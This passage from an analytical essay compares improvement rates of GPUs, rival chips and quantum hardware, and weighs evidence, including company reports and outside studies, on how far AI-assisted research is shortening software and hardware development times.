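years if the rival doesn't improve in the meantime. That is 5.8 years for a tenfold advantage, 11.5 for a hundredfold one and 17.3 for a thousandfold one. Rising budgets still help the incumbent indirectly, because they pay for better factories and software.

Performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, or about 54 in a decade, which is less than the factor of 100 to 1,000 that Cireşan's team reported for earlier decades. Competing hardware therefore has to keep up with slower improvement in conventional chips than it did when Intel made ETANN.

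Better methods can matter more than better chips. Epoch AI's main estimate is that improvements in methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 6 a year, or about 7,800 over five years. Rival hardware that can run the same methods keeps its advantage, but hardware that needs a different kind of network could lose it within two years unless its own methods improve too.

As GPUs get cheaper, the problem size at which a quantum computer breaks even with them rises. If GPUs become 7.3 times cheaper per operation and quantum computers don't improve, the slowdown that Gundlach and colleagues estimated grows by the same factor. The break-even size then rises 54-fold for a quadratic speedup but only about 8-fold for an exponential one. Quantum hardware has to improve by about half each year to keep the break-even size from rising.

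### Whether AI is shortening the delays

AI could shorten these delays by doing some of the research. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. Claude's share of the code also doesn't show how much faster results arrive, because code is an input to research.

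OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

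Outside evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, and newer models may do better. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Other steps evidently still hold up the work, even when coding is faster.

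Amdahl's law explains why software should still speed up more than hardware. Suppose a software project takes 12 months, nine for coding and analysis and three for training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 3.9 months, less than a third of the original time. Now suppose a new kind of chip takes 20 years, five for design and analysis and 15 for building factories, making prototypes and testing them. Making the design and analysis ten times faster only reduces the total to 15.5 years.

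The physical steps are hard to speed up. A chip spends months in the factory, and engineers often learn about a defect only after making many copies. In the mid-2000s, researchers working on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography still had to find out how long their mirrors and light sources would last, which takes time however good the analysis is. AI can help by choosing better experiments or running more of them in parallel, but a laboratory still needs the equipment to carry them out.

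Software can also reduce the hardware a task needs. Better algorithms and AI-designed error-correcting codes have begun to do this for quantum computers, which could make a useful machine available years sooner even if manufacturing gets no faster. But developers can use a better training method on their existing GPUs within months, so faster AI research is likely to help scaling first and widen the gap that new hardware has to close.
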